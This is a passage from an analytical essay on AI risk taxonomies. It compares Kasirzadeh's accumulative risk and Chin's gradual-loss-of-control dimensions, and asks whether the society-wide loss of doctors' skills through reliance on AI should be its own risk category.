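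Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread across the world quickly, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the activities it interrupted resumed.

Another objection is that nobody can track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor critical thresholds and look for early warnings, but leaves working out the thresholds to later research. For colonoscopy, the threshold would be the smallest number of doctors able to work without AI from which a country could rebuild that skill. The retraining calculations above suggest this number may be very low.

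### Seven dimensions of a pathway

Chin describes catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. The profile for gradual loss of control, which Chin defines in nearly the same terms as Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, is the natural one to compare with the country version:

| Dimension | Gradual loss of control, in Chin's text | The country without unaided doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: does anyone intend the harm? | No | No |
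| Competency: does the AI succeed or fail? | Variable | It succeeds for years, then fails |
| Entity: do people or AI cause the harm? | Variable | Both |
| Polarity: one agent or many? | Many | Many hospitals, perhaps one supplier |
| Linearity: a simple chain, or feedback? | Feedback | Feedback, as fewer doctors can teach |
| Reach: does the harm stay with those involved? | Yes | Doubtful |
| Order: a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | Variable | A knock-on effect of changes in training |

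The match is close except on reach. Patients take part in the examination, so one could count them among those involved. But people who fall ill twenty years later had no say in how hospitals trained their doctors, so the harm to them looks like a spillover.

The summary table in Chin's paper labels gradual loss of control "competent" and "first-order", but the text gives "variable" for both. The country would fit the table's labels less well, because its patients suffer when the software fails and as an indirect result of decisions about training. The profile can also hide differences in mechanism. In Chin's example pathway, AI displaces workers who then cannot afford to live, whereas the doctors here lose their skills while still employed.

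Chin's precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading worsened a plunge in American share prices and almost $1 trillion in market value disappeared. Traders had adopted automated systems over years, and the crash took minutes, which matches the country version of the scenario. But prices rebounded within half an hour, so the crash, like COVID-19, is an example of a fragile system that recovered.

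Chin doesn't estimate severity or probability, so the dimensions are mainly useful for choosing remedies. Because hospitals want capable software, Chin would expect most risk management to happen after the software is released. Here, that means protecting training and the reserve of teachers more than restricting the model.

### Whether the society-wide harm needs its own category

Supporters of a separate category can point to how little attention these harms receive. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to cognition or mental health. They found none on deskilling in any year since 2022. They also found that seven leading developers underplayed these threats in documents about their models. Their search would have missed relevant papers that used other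 words, as well as studies published in medical journals, such as the colonoscopy ones.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that developers prioritise harms that regulators cover and harms that people can identify in a piece of text or an image. A separate entry in a regulator's list could help with regulatory coverage, but it would not make a slow loss of skill easier to see. An entry also doesn't guarantee attention, since DeepMind's researchers listed overreliance in 2021 and the conferences still neglected it. Supporters could reply that those entries mostly describe individual users, so nobody has yet tried a category for the society-wide harm. A British government paper offers a partial precedent. According to Chin, it lists overreliance as one of three broad pathways to catastrophe, alongside misalignment and a single point of failure.

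Opponents worry about double-counting. A country that depends on one software supplier already fits MIT's category for concentrated power. If nobody can question the software, it also fits the category for lack of transparency, which includes being unable to find and correct errors. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is widely distributed today partly because economies and states need people's work and consent, and that this check may weaken as AI replaces people. On that view, lost skill is a step towards concentrated power rather than a separate harm. If three categories each included the country's 14,200 deaths a year, the total would be 42,600.

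But existing categories overlap too. Saeri and colleagues accept that AI help with a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and they keep both categories because they address different questions. A society-wide loss of competence is also a distinct problem. A country that had lost its medical competence could not check the software or manage without it, even if every doctor had a secure job, the public owned the software, and the software had no goals that conflicted with anyone's.

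The thin evidence is a stronger objection, since *Augmentation or erosion?* counts only the Polish study as direct evidence of clinical deskilling. Advocates can also overstate the evidence. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe the Polish examinations as randomly assigned to AI or no AI, but the study was observational. Still, weak evidence is a better reason to withhold a severity score than to withhold a category. MIT's scheme, for example, has an entry for AI welfare, though experts had even less evidence about it.

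Kasirzadeh instead proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Separate schemes for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps in which damage can accumulate unnoticed, which Kasirzadeh calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Adding another isolated category could make this problem worse.

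Whether to list the harm separately probably depends on what the list is for. In the EU's code of practice, a separate entry would be worth some overlap, because providers can easily leave out a risk that the code doesn't name. In a catalogue like MIT's, adding labels for scale and recoverability to existing entries would make the harm visible with less double-counting. A health ministry could act before either list changes by testing a sample of doctors without the software each year and counting how many can still teach.
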